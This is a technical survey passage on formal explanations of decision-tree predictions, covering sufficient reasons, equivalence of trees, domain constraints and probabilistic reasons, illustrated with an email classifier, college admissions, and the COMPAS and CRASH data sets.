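Arenas and colleagues start from the view that no single kind of explanation is always best, and propose languages in which users can state what they want. Their first language, FOIL, is ordinary first-order logic with two basic statements about partial assignments. Pos(x) means that x is an instance of the positive class, and x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value. From these, a user can build the statement SR(x, y), "y is sufficient for the prediction on x", and then define a sufficient reason with no redundant condition:

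SR(x, y) and, for every z, if z ⊂ y then not SR(x, z).

Arenas and colleagues proved that no FOIL formula can define a smallest sufficient reason, because FOIL cannot compare the number of conditions in two rules. Some FOIL queries are also too hard to answer with a reasonable number of calls to a logic solver, even for trees. To address both problems, the researchers added a comparison of sizes and restricted how formulas can refer to "every" partial assignment. One of the resulting languages, OPT-DT-FOIL, lets users state what an explanation should minimize, and answering a query takes only a polynomial number of solver calls. The researchers' program covers only part of the language, but it answers queries in seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features.

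Such a language can express questions about more than one instance. Suppose someone wants to know why the tree predicts "skips" for both a long and a short follow-up from a stranger. The emails follow different paths, so no path rule covers both. A query for a shared sufficient reason returns "follow-up and unknown author". A user can also ask for a reason that includes a particular feature, such as one they can change.

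### What a single rule can hide

A reader who sees only "if length is long, predict skips" might shorten the email and expect the person to read it. The rule is correct, but if the email is a follow-up from a stranger, the classifier will still predict skips after it is shortened. To avoid this mistake, the reader would need to know that an email doesn't have to be long for the classifier to predict skips.

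The choice of which reason to report matters more when one of them involves a feature that should not count. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second version of their college-admissions classifier, which also admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and come from a rich hometown. One applicant passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown, so her admission has two sufficient reasons, "passed the exam and has high grades" and "passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown". If the college reports only the first, the decision looks entirely merit-based.

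This decision doesn't depend on her hometown, since her grades would have been enough. But the second reason proves that hometown matters to the classifier. Without the hometown condition, that reason would no longer guarantee admission, so the classifier must reject at least one applicant who passed the exam but doesn't come from a rich hometown. It would admit the same applicant if they came from a rich hometown and nothing else changed. Reporting only the first reason leaves out this evidence.

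*Sufficient Reasons*, part of the documentation for PyXAI, a software library for computing these explanations, gives a similar example. It explains one prediction by a tree trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The prediction has 15 sufficient reasons. The first one the program reports includes conditions on the person's prior offences, a "score factor" and whether the charge was a misdemeanor, but not race. Some of the others do include race. This is weaker evidence of bias than in the college example, because the data record race in several yes-or-no columns that the program treats as independent. A reason might need a race condition only to rule out impossible people, such as someone with two mutually exclusive entries. An auditor would still want to look into it, but couldn't tell from the first reason that race appears in any of the others.

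Whoever selects the rule therefore has considerable freedom, and can use it without saying anything false. With the deletion algorithm, they can do this by choosing the order in which conditions are tried for removal. For the orchid, trying x₁ first gives {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and trying x₂ first gives {x₁, x₄}. In general, the algorithm drops the first condition it tries unless that condition is necessary, so a college could keep hometown out of the explanation by trying it first. The choice may also be accidental. *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026) uses the same kind of deletion to find one explanation per person in a study of tech workplaces, and its algorithm does not specify the order of the features.

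### Selecting by preference

Recent work tries to base the selection on what users want. PyXAI lets a user give weights to features and then computes a preferred sufficient reason. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) instead learns the weights, scoring each explanation of a step in a puzzle such as a Sudoku by a weighted sum of its properties. In one of its examples, an explanation that uses eight facts and one constraint is easier to understand than one that uses four facts and three constraints, even though it is larger. Conditions in a path rule are more alike than facts and constraints, but they can still differ in how familiar they are or how easily someone could change them, and counting conditions ignores these differences.

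*Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) shows, in a more general logical setting, that several explanations can remain after removing unnecessary parts or minimizing size, and adds a ranking by priority. Someone still has to supply the priorities. *XABPs* (2025), which concerns automated business processes, lists this as an open challenge because users' preferences can change as they learn more and can conflict, for instance when they want an explanation to be both detailed and concise.

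Fixing the weights or the order of deletion in advance would stop a developer from choosing a convenient criterion for each person, but a fixed order could still try deleting hometown first for every applicant. A developer could guard against this by also publishing the relevant conditions for each decision, which are quick to compute for a tree. An applicant could then see that hometown occurs in some reason even when the reported rule omits it.

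## Do two trees that classify identically give the same rules?

The email tree tests length first because length separated the training examples best. A different sample could have put another feature at the root. The tree below tests author first and classifies all eight possible emails the same way as the email tree.

```
Author
├─ known ───► Length
│             ├─ long ──► skips
│             └─ short ─► reads
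└─ unknown ─► Length
              ├─ long ──► skips
              └─ short ─► Thread
                          ├─ new ───────► reads
                          └─ follow-up ─► skips
```

The path rules are different, however. Only the short follow-up from an unknown author keeps the conditions it had.

| Email | Rule with length at the root | Rule with author at the root | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
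| Long, known author | long | known, long | long |
| Long, unknown author | long | unknown, long | long (for a follow-up, also: follow-up, unknown) |
| Short, new, known author | short, new | known, short | short, new; or short, known |
| Short, new, unknown author | short, new | unknown, short, new | short, new |
| Short, follow-up, known author | short, follow-up, known | known, short | short, known |
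| Short, follow-up, unknown author | short, follow-up, unknown | unknown, short, follow-up | follow-up, unknown |

Splitting on author first removes the unnecessary thread condition from the rule for a short follow-up from a known author, but it adds an author condition to the rules for long emails, for which "long" was enough before. Four of the new tree's five paths contain a redundant condition, compared with two of four in the original.

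Deleting the redundant conditions makes the two trees' rules agree for every kind of email except one. For a short email that starts a new thread and comes from a known author, one tree gives "short and new" and the other gives "short and known author". Neither rule contains a redundant condition, so deleting redundant conditions can't make them match.

The last column is the same for both trees because whether a partial assignment is sufficient depends only on the classes of its completions, not on the order of the tests. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove this and the converse: if two classifiers have the same sufficient reasons for every class, they classify every instance identically.

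A college could therefore keep hometown out of the explanation for the applicant with high grades and a rich hometown, either by testing grades first or by choosing the order of deletion. No one could detect this from the tree's predictions.

### One formula for all equivalent trees

Two trees are *predictively equivalent* if they give the same class to every instance in the feature space. Agreement on the training data is not enough. Suppose the author-first tree tested thread directly below "unknown", without testing length there. This variant would have four leaves and would still classify all eighteen training examples correctly. But the training data is missing one kind of email, a long one that starts a new thread and comes from an unknown author. The variant would predict "reads" for it, while the original tree predicts "skips".

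McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, remove the order of the tests by rewriting each tree as a minimal "or of ands", which logicians call a minimal disjunctive normal form. For the class "reads" in the original email tree, the procedure works as follows:

1. Join the paths to "reads" with "or". This gives "short and new, or short and follow-up and known".
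2. Find all the sufficient reasons for the class. The two paths take opposite conditions on thread and conflict on nothing else, so combining them gives "short and known". This makes the longer path unnecessary.
3. Keep the smallest selection of reasons that covers every email in the class. Here both are needed, and the result is "short and new, or short and known".

The same steps for the other class give "long, or follow-up and unknown". Starting from the author-first tree leads to the same two formulas.

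Step 3 can discard valid reasons. The four-leaf variant predicts "reads" for "unknown and new, or known and short". "Short and new" is also sufficient, since the variant predicts "reads" for such an email whoever wrote it, but the other two reasons already cover all of these emails. A minimal formula therefore describes the whole classifier compactly but may omit some of the reasons for an individual prediction. For applications that need them all, McTavish and colleagues use the complete list from step 2, the *Blake canonical form*.

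### How common are equivalent trees?

Six trees without needless tests make the email predictions, two for each choice of root. To see how often such duplicates occur in practice, McTavish and colleagues examined *Rashomon sets*, which contain every model of a given kind that performs almost as well as the best one. They scored each tree by its share of training errors plus 0.01 per leaf, allowed at most three tests on a path, and kept all trees within 0.02 of the best score. On the email data, a tree with four leaves and no errors gets the best score, 0.04. The five-leaf trees score 0.05, so all six would be in the set.

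In a follow-up, *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) found many more duplicates. The earlier method treated each threshold as an independent yes-or-no feature, so it counted two trees as different even if they disagreed only about impossible cases, such as a person who is under 30 but not under 40. The newer method excludes these cases. The figures below are averages over five training samples from each data set.

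| Data set | All near-optimal trees | Without tests whose two leaves have the same class | Distinct classifiers, 2025 method | Distinct classifiers, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| FICO | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |
| Wisconsin | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |

For COMPAS, only 5% of the near-optimal trees are left. The decrease from 12,785 to 3,913 comes from removing trees with plainly pointless tests, but the remaining trees still include about six for every distinct classifier. For the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the number of trees falls much less in the last step. Some of the features in that dataset are closely related, such as the area and perimeter of a cell nucleus, and the 2026 method doesn't exclude impossible combinations of different features.

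### Consequences for feature importance

The order of the tests also affects some popular measures of how much a feature matters. *Gini importance* credits a feature with the amount by which its tests reduce the mixture of classes. If a share p of the inputs at a node belongs to one of two classes, the mixture there is 2p(1 − p), weighted by the share of all inputs that reach the node. If all eight emails are equally common, the two email trees give these scores:

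| Feature | Length at the root | Author at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 67% |
| Thread | 13% | 27% |
| Author | 27% | 7% |

This classifier predicts "reads" for a short email if the thread is new or the author is known, so thread and author have interchangeable roles. But the original tree gives author twice the importance of thread, and the author-first tree gives thread four times the importance of author.

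McTavish and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the class is 1 when two fair coins both land heads. Whichever coin the tree tests second gets twice the importance of the other. They then trained trees to predict a class that depends on ten features, with two irrelevant features added. Changing only the random seed gave three equivalent trees with very different importance scores, and some of the ten useful features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones. This problem doesn't affect measures that use only a model's predictions, such as permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records the effect.

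Duplicates can also distort importance scores that average over many models. The *Rashomon importance distribution* summarizes a feature's importance across all near-optimal trees, so a classifier that many trees can express is counted many times. In a simulation with a known correct answer, keeping one tree per classifier reduced the error for each of three features by 22% or 23%. On COMPAS, the shift was statistically significant but small. For each of the three features that mattered, the share of trees below any given importance level changed by at most seven percentage points. On a Dutch data set about reoffending, the largest change was 23 points.

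### What if a value is missing?

Suppose a short email comes from a known author, but nobody recorded whether it starts a new thread. The original tree tests length, then thread, and can't continue, even though the prediction would be "reads" whether or not the thread is new. The author-first tree predicts "reads" without testing thread, but it can't classify a long email with no recorded author, which the original tree classifies by length alone.

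Of the 16 sufficient partial assignments for this classifier, walking down the original tree classifies 14 and walking down the author-first tree classifies 11. No feature order classifies all 16. A tree with length at the root cannot classify a follow-up from an unknown author if length is missing, and a tree with either other feature at the root cannot classify a long email if that feature is missing.

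McTavish and colleagues prove that their formula gives a prediction exactly when the tree assigns the same class to every completion of the recorded values, which are then called a sufficient partial assignment. Any method of guessing the missing values would then lead to the same prediction, and the reason they are missing doesn't affect it. But if people tend to leave a field blank for reasons connected with the true class, the blank may contain useful information that the tree doesn't use.

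To measure the benefit, they trained trees with at most three tests per path and deleted values at random. With half the values missing, checking all completions classified between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many inputs as walking down the tree, depending on the data set. Walking down the tree is a low baseline here, since all three tests on a path have recorded values only one time in eight. The experiment also favored checking completions by deleting each threshold separately, so that "age under 40" could survive when "age under 30" was missing. When the researchers deleted whole features instead, the benefit was smaller but still substantial.

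Ignoring the tree's order can also save money when each value has a price, as with medical tests. McTavish and colleagues assigned random prices to features and trained a program to choose which value to buy next, stopping once the prediction was settled. On all four of their main data sets, this cost less on average than buying values in the tree's order and gave identical predictions.

### Is the minimal formula necessary?

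Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that equivalent trees are common and worth removing. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, they object to the Quine–McCluskey method, a 1950s procedure that McTavish and colleagues use to compute the minimal formula.

One objection is that the method can take too long to run. It lists all the sufficient reasons for a class before it selects the smallest group, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built a family of trees to trigger this growth. The minimization took 40 seconds for a tree with 33 nodes and 46 minutes for one with 39. They stopped it after more than 41 hours on a tree with 45 nodes.

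They also question whether the method always recognizes equivalent trees, because a classifier can have several minimal formulas. For example, suppose a classifier predicts "yes" unless three yes-or-no features a, b and c all have the same value. Both of these formulas describe it, and neither can be shortened:

- (a and not b) or (b and not c) or (c and not a)
- (b and not a) or (c and not b) or (a and not c)

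If a program produced one formula for one tree and the other for an equivalent tree, it would wrongly report that the trees differ. McTavish and colleagues guard against this by sorting the reasons and requiring the program to make the same selection every time, and their proof of correctness is valid under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that nobody has formally verified that SymPy, the software library involved, always makes the same selection, though they report no case in which it failed to. Such a failure could only leave duplicates in the set, since trees that classify differently cannot have the same formula. The 2025 counts might therefore be too high, but not too low.

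Marques-Silva and Ignatiev propose an alternative that needs no formula. It compares each path of one tree with every path of the other tree that ends in a different class. If two such paths are compatible, some input follows both, and the trees classify it differently. If every pair conflicts, the trees are equivalent. The two email trees have ten such pairs, and all of them conflict. For the original tree and the four-leaf variant, the paths "long, predict skips" and "unknown and new, predict reads" are compatible, and together they describe the email on which the trees disagree.

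Comparing two trees of 1,203 nodes this way took 3.7 seconds, and comparing two trees of 6,003 nodes took just under eight minutes. The basic idea is much older. In the 1990s, Zantema's *Decision Trees* gave an equivalence test whose running time is at most proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes. This is a better bound than the one Marques-Silva and Ignatiev state for their test.

Handling missing values doesn't require a minimal formula either, because a linear-time search of the tree can check whether the recorded values are enough to determine the prediction. McTavish and colleagues added this method to a later version of their paper, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that earlier work had already solved the problem.

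The objection about computation is clearly right for large trees. It matters less for the 2025 experiments, where most trees had at most eight leaves, and it doesn't affect the findings about duplicates or feature importance. But trees used in practice can be larger. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a 161-node tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

### A faster way to remove duplicates

In their 2026 paper, McTavish and colleagues agree that the minimization is too expensive for anything but shallow trees. They add that comparing trees in pairs has its own problem when the set is large. The COMPAS set of 12,785 trees contains about 82 million pairs. Their new method keeps a list of test inputs that tells apart all the distinct trees found so far, and processes each new tree as follows:

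1. Classify the listed inputs with the new tree.
2. If no earlier tree gave the same series of answers, keep the new tree.
3. If one did, compare the two trees directly. If they are equivalent, discard the new one.
4. If they are not, the comparison produces an input on which they differ. Add it to the list and keep both trees.

Each new tree requires at most one direct comparison, so the COMPAS set needs at most 12,785. In the experiments, this method was several orders of magnitude faster than either earlier approach. It also avoids the dispute about SymPy because it compares predictions rather than formulas.

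From each group of equivalent trees, the method can keep one with the fewest leaves. For the email predictions, that would eliminate the four trees with five leaves and leave two with four. Both test length first, then one tests thread and the other tests author. The choice between them still determines whether a short email in a new thread from a known author gets the rule "short and new" or "short and known author".

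## Must the class hold for every completion?

A path rule covers every completion of its conditions, including combinations of values that never occur. Suppose that in one person's inbox, follow-ups always come from known authors. Two of the eight kinds of email, long and short follow-ups from unknown authors, then never occur. The tree predicts "reads" for all three remaining kinds of short email, so "if length is short, predict reads" has no exceptions in this inbox. Over the whole feature space, the rule has one exception, the short follow-up from an unknown author, and a sufficient reason needs a second condition to exclude it.

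A rule can omit that second condition if we count only the inputs that can occur, or if we count every input but accept a rule that gives the right class for most of them.

### Counting only possible inputs

A *domain constraint* restricts which instances can occur. Let C be the set of instances that satisfy all the constraints. A partial assignment e is sufficient under C if

for every z ∈ comp(e) ∩ C, κ(z) = c,

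and it is a sufficient reason under C if no condition can be dropped. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, arrive at this definition by treating the classifier as undefined outside C.

They also show that existing algorithms can compute these reasons. To explain a prediction of class c, one relabels every impossible input as c, then looks for ordinary sufficient reasons. For the inbox above, explaining "reads" means relabeling both kinds of follow-up from a stranger as "reads", after which "short" is sufficient. Giving impossible inputs the opposite class leads to longer rules, because each rule then has to exclude them too.

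Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason under the constraints. Adding constraints therefore never makes the shortest reason longer, although the number of reasons can go up or down.

They tried this on a tree that predicts whether a patient will recover within six months of a head injury, trained on data from 6,945 patients in the CRASH clinical trial. The data represent age with seven yes-or-no features, one for each age band, and exactly one is true for each patient. The rules for one patient in age band 1 were as follows.

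| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Path rule | eye score 1, pupil category 1, motor score 5, not age band 6, not age band 7 |
| Sufficient reason without constraints | pupil category 1, motor score 5, not age band 6, not age band 7 |
| Shortest sufficient reason with constraints | pupil category 1, motor score 5, age band 1 |

About 95% of the instances examined had a reason with at most two conditions. Among the others, the constraints raised the share whose shortest reason had three conditions from 27% to 56%, and lowered the share that needed five from 44% to 7%.

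The three-condition rule for this patient is shorter than the four-condition one but applies to fewer people, because it covers only age band 1 and the longer rule covers bands 1 to 5. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either and report both. The dilemma comes partly from how the data represent age. If age is a single feature with a set of allowed values, as in the path rules for numerical features, the reason becomes "pupil category 1, motor score 5, age band 1 to 5". This reason has three conditions and covers everyone the four-condition rule covers.

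### Preferring the rule that covers more

Constraints can also produce reasons that are correct but unhelpful. Suppose instead that every short email comes from a known author. For a long email from an unknown author, "long" and "author is unknown" are each sufficient for "skips". The second is sufficient only because emails from unknown authors are always long.

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* removes such reasons by comparing coverage, here the set of possible instances that satisfy a rule. A *coverage-based reason* for an instance is a partial assignment that agrees with the instance and meets two requirements:

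1. It is sufficient under the constraints.
2. No other sufficient partial assignment for the instance covers all the same possible instances and at least one more.

"Long" covers four possible emails, and "author is unknown" covers two of those four, so only "long" is a coverage-based reason.

The number of unhelpful reasons can be enormous. Suppose a tree has a single test and predicts class 1 if feature 21 is 1. Suppose also that a constraint makes feature 21 equal to 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty features are 1. For the instance with only 1s, any ten of those twenty features form a sufficient reason under the constraint, which gives 184,756 reasons that don't include the feature the tree tests. The only coverage-based reason with no unnecessary conditions is "feature 21 is 1".

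The definition compares the sets of instances that rules cover, so a rule is not automatically preferred because it covers more inputs. Without constraints, both sufficient reasons for a long follow-up email from an unknown author are coverage-based. "Long" covers more emails than "follow-up and unknown author", but it does not cover the short email that the second rule covers.

A coverage-based reason can also contain unnecessary conditions. If rain always makes the road wet, "rain" and "rain and wet road" cover the same cases. The paper therefore defines a *minimal* version, from which no condition can be dropped, and a *preferred* version, which keeps only one of several minimal reasons with the same coverage. Without constraints, the minimal version is the same as an ordinary sufficient reason.

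These improvements make computation harder. For an arbitrary classifier, deciding whether a sufficient partial assignment is a coverage-based reason is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. Complicated constraints make sufficiency hard to check even for a tree with one test. If the tree predicts class 1 when feature z is 1, a rule with no conditions guarantees class 1 exactly when the constraints rule out every instance with z = 0. Checking this means solving the constraints, which in general is as hard as SAT. The check stays easy for simpler constraints, such as the Horn clauses that Izza and colleagues allow.

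Software can already find coverage-based reasons for trees of moderate size. *Coverage Reasons*, from CRIL, the French laboratory that develops PyXAI, explains one prediction by a 66-node tree trained on Australian credit data. The reason has six conditions, each on a different feature, and none can be dropped. Training the tree and finding the reason took about 1.5 seconds when the laboratory ran the example in June 2026.

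### Where constraints come from, and what happens if they are wrong

According to PyXAI's *Theories*, constraints can come from experts or from the types of the features. Those that come from the types are the safest, because they hold as long as the data are recorded correctly. For example, anyone under 30 is also under 40, and a patient belongs to exactly one age band. These constraints are also very common. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) points out that the conditions in a tree learned from numerical or categorical features are usually dependent.

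Experts can supply richer constraints, but these can produce surprising reasons. Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognize tic-tac-toe positions that x has won, and added the rules that x moves first and the players take turns. One position has x's across the top row and o's in the two bottom corners. A sufficient reason for predicting that x has won is that the bottom-right square contains an o and the center, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty. This reason includes no x's, but Gorji and Rubin show that it makes sense for a finished game, since o has no winning line and the board isn't full. A reader would have to work that out.

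Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints are *hard*, meaning that no excluded instance ever appears. If one appears, the rule no longer guarantees anything about it. Three of the eighteen training examples in Poole and Mackworth's data violate the constraint that follow-ups always come from known authors. Two of these are short, so the rule "if length is short, predict reads" would give the wrong prediction for two of the eleven short emails.

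Constraints inferred from data are even riskier, because a combination may be missing only by chance. For example, the training set has no long email that starts a new thread and comes from an unknown author. If we treated that gap as a constraint, "new thread and unknown author" would become a sufficient reason for "reads", but it would fail as soon as a long email with those features arrived.

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* also studies a version that considers only the instances in a data set. With m instances and n features, finding one irreducible reason takes time proportional to at most m × n², even if nothing is known about how the classifier works. However, this version loses *coherence*, the property that rules for different classes never apply to the same possible instance. In the training data, "new thread and unknown author" guarantees "reads" and "long"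 guarantees "skips", but a long email from an unknown author that starts a new thread satisfies both conditions. In the paper's own example, a classifier of mammals, if the explanation for a mouse is that it milks its young and the explanation for an eagle is that it lays eggs, a platypus satisfies both.

A rule that depends on a constraint should therefore state it. For example, a reader who sees "If length is short, predict reads, assuming that follow-ups always come from known authors" can notice when the assumption fails.

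### Accepting most completions

Another option is to keep all the completions but allow some exceptions. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, call a partial assignment e a *δ-sufficient reason* for an instance x if it agrees with x and

|{z ∈ comp(e) : κ(z) = κ(x)}| / |comp(e)| ≥ δ.

The threshold δ is above 0 and at most 1. With δ = 1, every completion must get the same class, as before. A δ-sufficient reason may contain unnecessary conditions, so it is called *minimal* if no smaller part of it meets the threshold, and *minimum* if no other δ-sufficient reason for the instance has fewer conditions.

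The share is easy to compute for a tree. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) count the completions that follow each path by multiplying the number of values still available for each feature. For "short", the count is zero on the "long" path, two on the "short, new" path, and one on each of the other two. Three of the four completions get "reads".

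For the short follow-up from a known author, the shares are:

| Conditions | Completions | Share that gets "reads" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3/8 |
| Short | 4 | 3/4 |
| Follow-up | 4 | 1/4 |
| Known author | 4 | 1/2 |
| Short, follow-up | 2 | 1/2 |
| Short, known author | 2 | 1 |
| Follow-up, known author | 2 | 1/2 |
| Short, follow-up, known author | 1 | 1 |

Adding "follow-up" to "short" lowers the share from 3/4 to 1/2, so an extra condition can reduce certainty. This happens because the share for "short" is an average over two groups. All short emails in new threads get "reads", but only half of the short follow-ups do. A condition on the thread selects one of these groups. A share of 1 can't fall when a condition is added, because every group must also have a share of 1.

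This breaks the deletion algorithm, which relied on the fact that a condition it once had to keep would always be needed. With δ = 3/4, suppose the algorithm tries to drop author, then thread, then length:

1. Without author, "short and follow-up" has a share of 1/2, so author stays.
2. Without thread, "short and known author" has a share of 1, so thread goes.
3. Without length, "known author" has a share of 1/2, so length stays.

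The result is "short and known author". But author can now be dropped after all, since "short" has a share of 3/4.

Repeating the pass solves the problem here, but not always. Arenas and colleagues give an example equivalent to a classifier with three binary features that predicts class 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and class 1 otherwise. For the instance with three 1s, dropping any one condition lowers the share of completions in class 1 from 1 to 1/2. Dropping all three brings it back up to 5/8. If δ is 5/8, the full set of conditions isn't minimal, but no single deletion leads to a smaller reason.

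### How hard is it to find a minimal reason?

For rules without exceptions, finding a minimal reason for a tree's prediction is easy, but finding a minimum one is hard. Arenas and colleagues proved that when exceptions are allowed, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimum δ-sufficient reason for any fixed δ, or a minimal one when δ is part of the input, unless P = NP. They left open whether finding a minimal reason is also hard for a fixed δ below 1.

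The proof for minimal reasons starts from a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network contains k points that are all joined to one another. The corresponding tree has a feature for each point, and the instance sets all of these features to 1. The tree is designed so that:

- leaving a point undefined lowers the share unless at least k − 1 of its neighbors are undefined too
- leaving two unconnected points undefined causes a loss that nothing else can make up for

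The share therefore stays at least as high only if some k of the undefined points are all joined to one another. Leaving any smaller group undefined lowers the share, so dropping one condition at a time gives no indication that a solution exists. A further construction turns this into the problem of finding a minimal reason. For minimum reasons, Kozachinskiy's result shows that even a rough approximation is intractable in the worst case.

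Some trees avoid these difficulties. A tree's *split number* is the largest number of features that any subtree shares with the rest of the tree. The original email tree tests each feature once, so its split number is 0. The version that tests author first has a split number of 1, because it tests length on both branches. If the split number is below some fixed limit, an algorithm can find a minimum reason in polynomial time by working up from the leaves. At each node, it stores the best share it can get for each number of conditions and each choice of shared features to keep.

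Minimal reasons are also easy to find for *monotone* trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. The email tree is monotone if we code a new thread as 1 and a follow-up as 0. If a reason in a monotone tree isn't minimal, we can drop some single condition and still have a reason, so repeating the deletion pass until nothing changes always finds a minimal one. This method fails for the classifier that predicts 0 for exactly two 1s because that classifier isn't monotone.

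For other trees, Arenas and colleagues used a SAT solver. They tested it on 25-pixel images of tall or wide rectangles. The table gives averages over three images for a tree with 50 leaves.

| Threshold δ | Conditions in a minimum reason | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 26.6 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.04 |

Allowing the class to differ in up to 5% of completions saved less than one condition on average and took over 700 times as long as allowing no exceptions. When no exceptions are allowed (δ = 1), the solver only checks which leaves are reachable. With a lower threshold, it must also count the completions that reach each leaf and add up the counts in binary. The strict version handled even 784-pixel images, taking at most about 2.6 seconds on average for trees with up to 500 leaves.

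### How much shorter do the rules become?

Izza and colleagues settle for *locally minimal* reasons, from which no single condition can be dropped without falling below the threshold. Their published algorithm makes only one pass, so it doesn't guarantee even this, as the email example shows. Repeating the pass would guarantee it and still take polynomial time. Their program also starts with the conditions whose removal lowers the share least, and this order gives the right answer for the email.

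The method was tested on trees of depth at most 16, with up to 500 instances explained per data set. Precision here is the share of completions that get the predicted class.

| Data set | Tests on the path | Conditions, δ = 1 | Conditions, δ = 0.95 (precision) | Conditions, δ = 0.9 (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 (98.6%) | 5.8 (95.2%) |
| Dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) |
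| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 (98.1%) | 3.3 (95.4%) |
| Letter | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.5%) | 7.8 (97.8%) |
| Soybean | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.2%) |
| Spambase | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 (96.5%) | 2.4 (92.2%) |
| Texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 (99.4%) | 5.4 (99.4%) |

Allowing exceptions made a large difference only for Spambase. For Adult and Letter, most of the reduction comes from merging repeated tests and removing redundant conditions, neither of which allows exceptions. Izza and colleagues justify exceptions partly by the limits of human memory, citing the estimate that people can handle seven items, plus or minus two. But the strict reasons already average fewer than nine conditions on every data set, so this argument is weak for trees of this size.

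The locally minimal reasons had, on average, at most 0.2 more conditions than the minimum ones, and in every test at least 96% of them were minimal. Finding one took 0.01 seconds or less on average, compared with up to 18 seconds for a minimum reason.

Allowing exceptions shortens rules much more for random forests than for single trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) uses a random sample of completions to estimate the share that keep the class, instead of computing it exactly. For single trees, its rules had almost the same length and precision as those from the dedicated method. For forests trained on the Ionosphere and German data sets, its rules were 87% and 74% shorter than strict ones, with an average precision of 97%.

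### Should every completion count equally?

All these percentages, like the earlier figures for how much of the feature space redundant paths cover, weight every combination of feature values equally. Most Spambase features are word frequencies, and any real email lacks most of the words, so random combinations look nothing like emails. A precision of 96.5% over such combinations is weak evidence of how often the rule would be right on real emails.

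The recidivism tree predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences, and 35 of the 39 possible values are above three. As a result, 5,578 of the 6,162 possible combinations (90.5%) get "yes". With δ = 0.9, a rule with no conditions would explain every "yes". If the designers had set the upper limit for prior offences at 100 instead of 38, the share would be 96%, even with the same thresholds and leaves.

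The shares can change considerably if they are based on frequencies in data instead. The last column below weights each kind of email by how often it occurs in the training examples, but the tree still determines the class.

| Conditions | Share of possible emails that gets "reads" | Share of matching training examples that gets "reads" |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 of 4 (75%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| New thread | 2 of 4 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
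| New thread, unknown author | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Short, follow-up | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The rule "new thread and unknown author" goes from being no better than a coin toss to having no exceptions, but only three emails match it. Each added condition leaves fewer matching examples, which makes estimates from data less reliable.

If features were independent but some values were more common than others, the exact method for trees would only need to multiply probabilities along each path instead of counting values. That product is wrong when features are dependent, as they are in the training data, where half of the emails from known authors are long but only one in six of those from unknown authors is. An exact calculation then needs a model of how the features vary together, and different models can give different shares for the same rule. The hardness results of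 Arenas and colleagues still apply in this more general setting, but their paper leaves open which trees remain easy to explain when features are correlated.

A domain constraint is an extreme case of such a distribution, in which impossible inputs have zero probability. If every other input has positive probability, a rule has a share of 1 exactly when it is sufficient under the constraint. A distribution can also represent inputs that are rare but possible, which a constraint must either count in full or exclude.

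### What can the exceptions hide?

A share describes all the inputs that a rule covers, but the reader often knows more about a particular input. "If length is short, predict reads" holds for 75% of possible short emails, but for only 50% of short follow-ups and for none of the short follow-ups from strangers. The rule is still true of the email it was meant to explain, but its percentage can't be carried over to another email.

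The exceptions may also all belong to the same group. Darwiche and Hirth's second college classifier admits anyone who passed the exam and meets at least one of four other criteria, including a rich hometown. Of the 16 combinations of these four criteria, only the one that meets none leads to rejection. "Passed the exam" therefore has a share of 15/16, or 94%, and would explain every admission with δ = 0.9. Yet every applicant who passes the exam and is rejected comes from a hometown that isn't rich, and hometown isn't part of the rule. A strict reason would also have to include at least one of the four criteria.

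Izza and colleagues criticize other explanation methods, including Anchors, for producing rules that fit more than one class. They argue that an explanation consistent with both approving and declining a loan gives no insight into why the bank declined it. This is a strong argument against rules with exceptions, including their own, because a rule with a precision of 95% is also consistent with both decisions. Their method has the advantage of computing the precision exactly for a tree, given its assumption about the inputs, so the reader knows how common the exceptions are.

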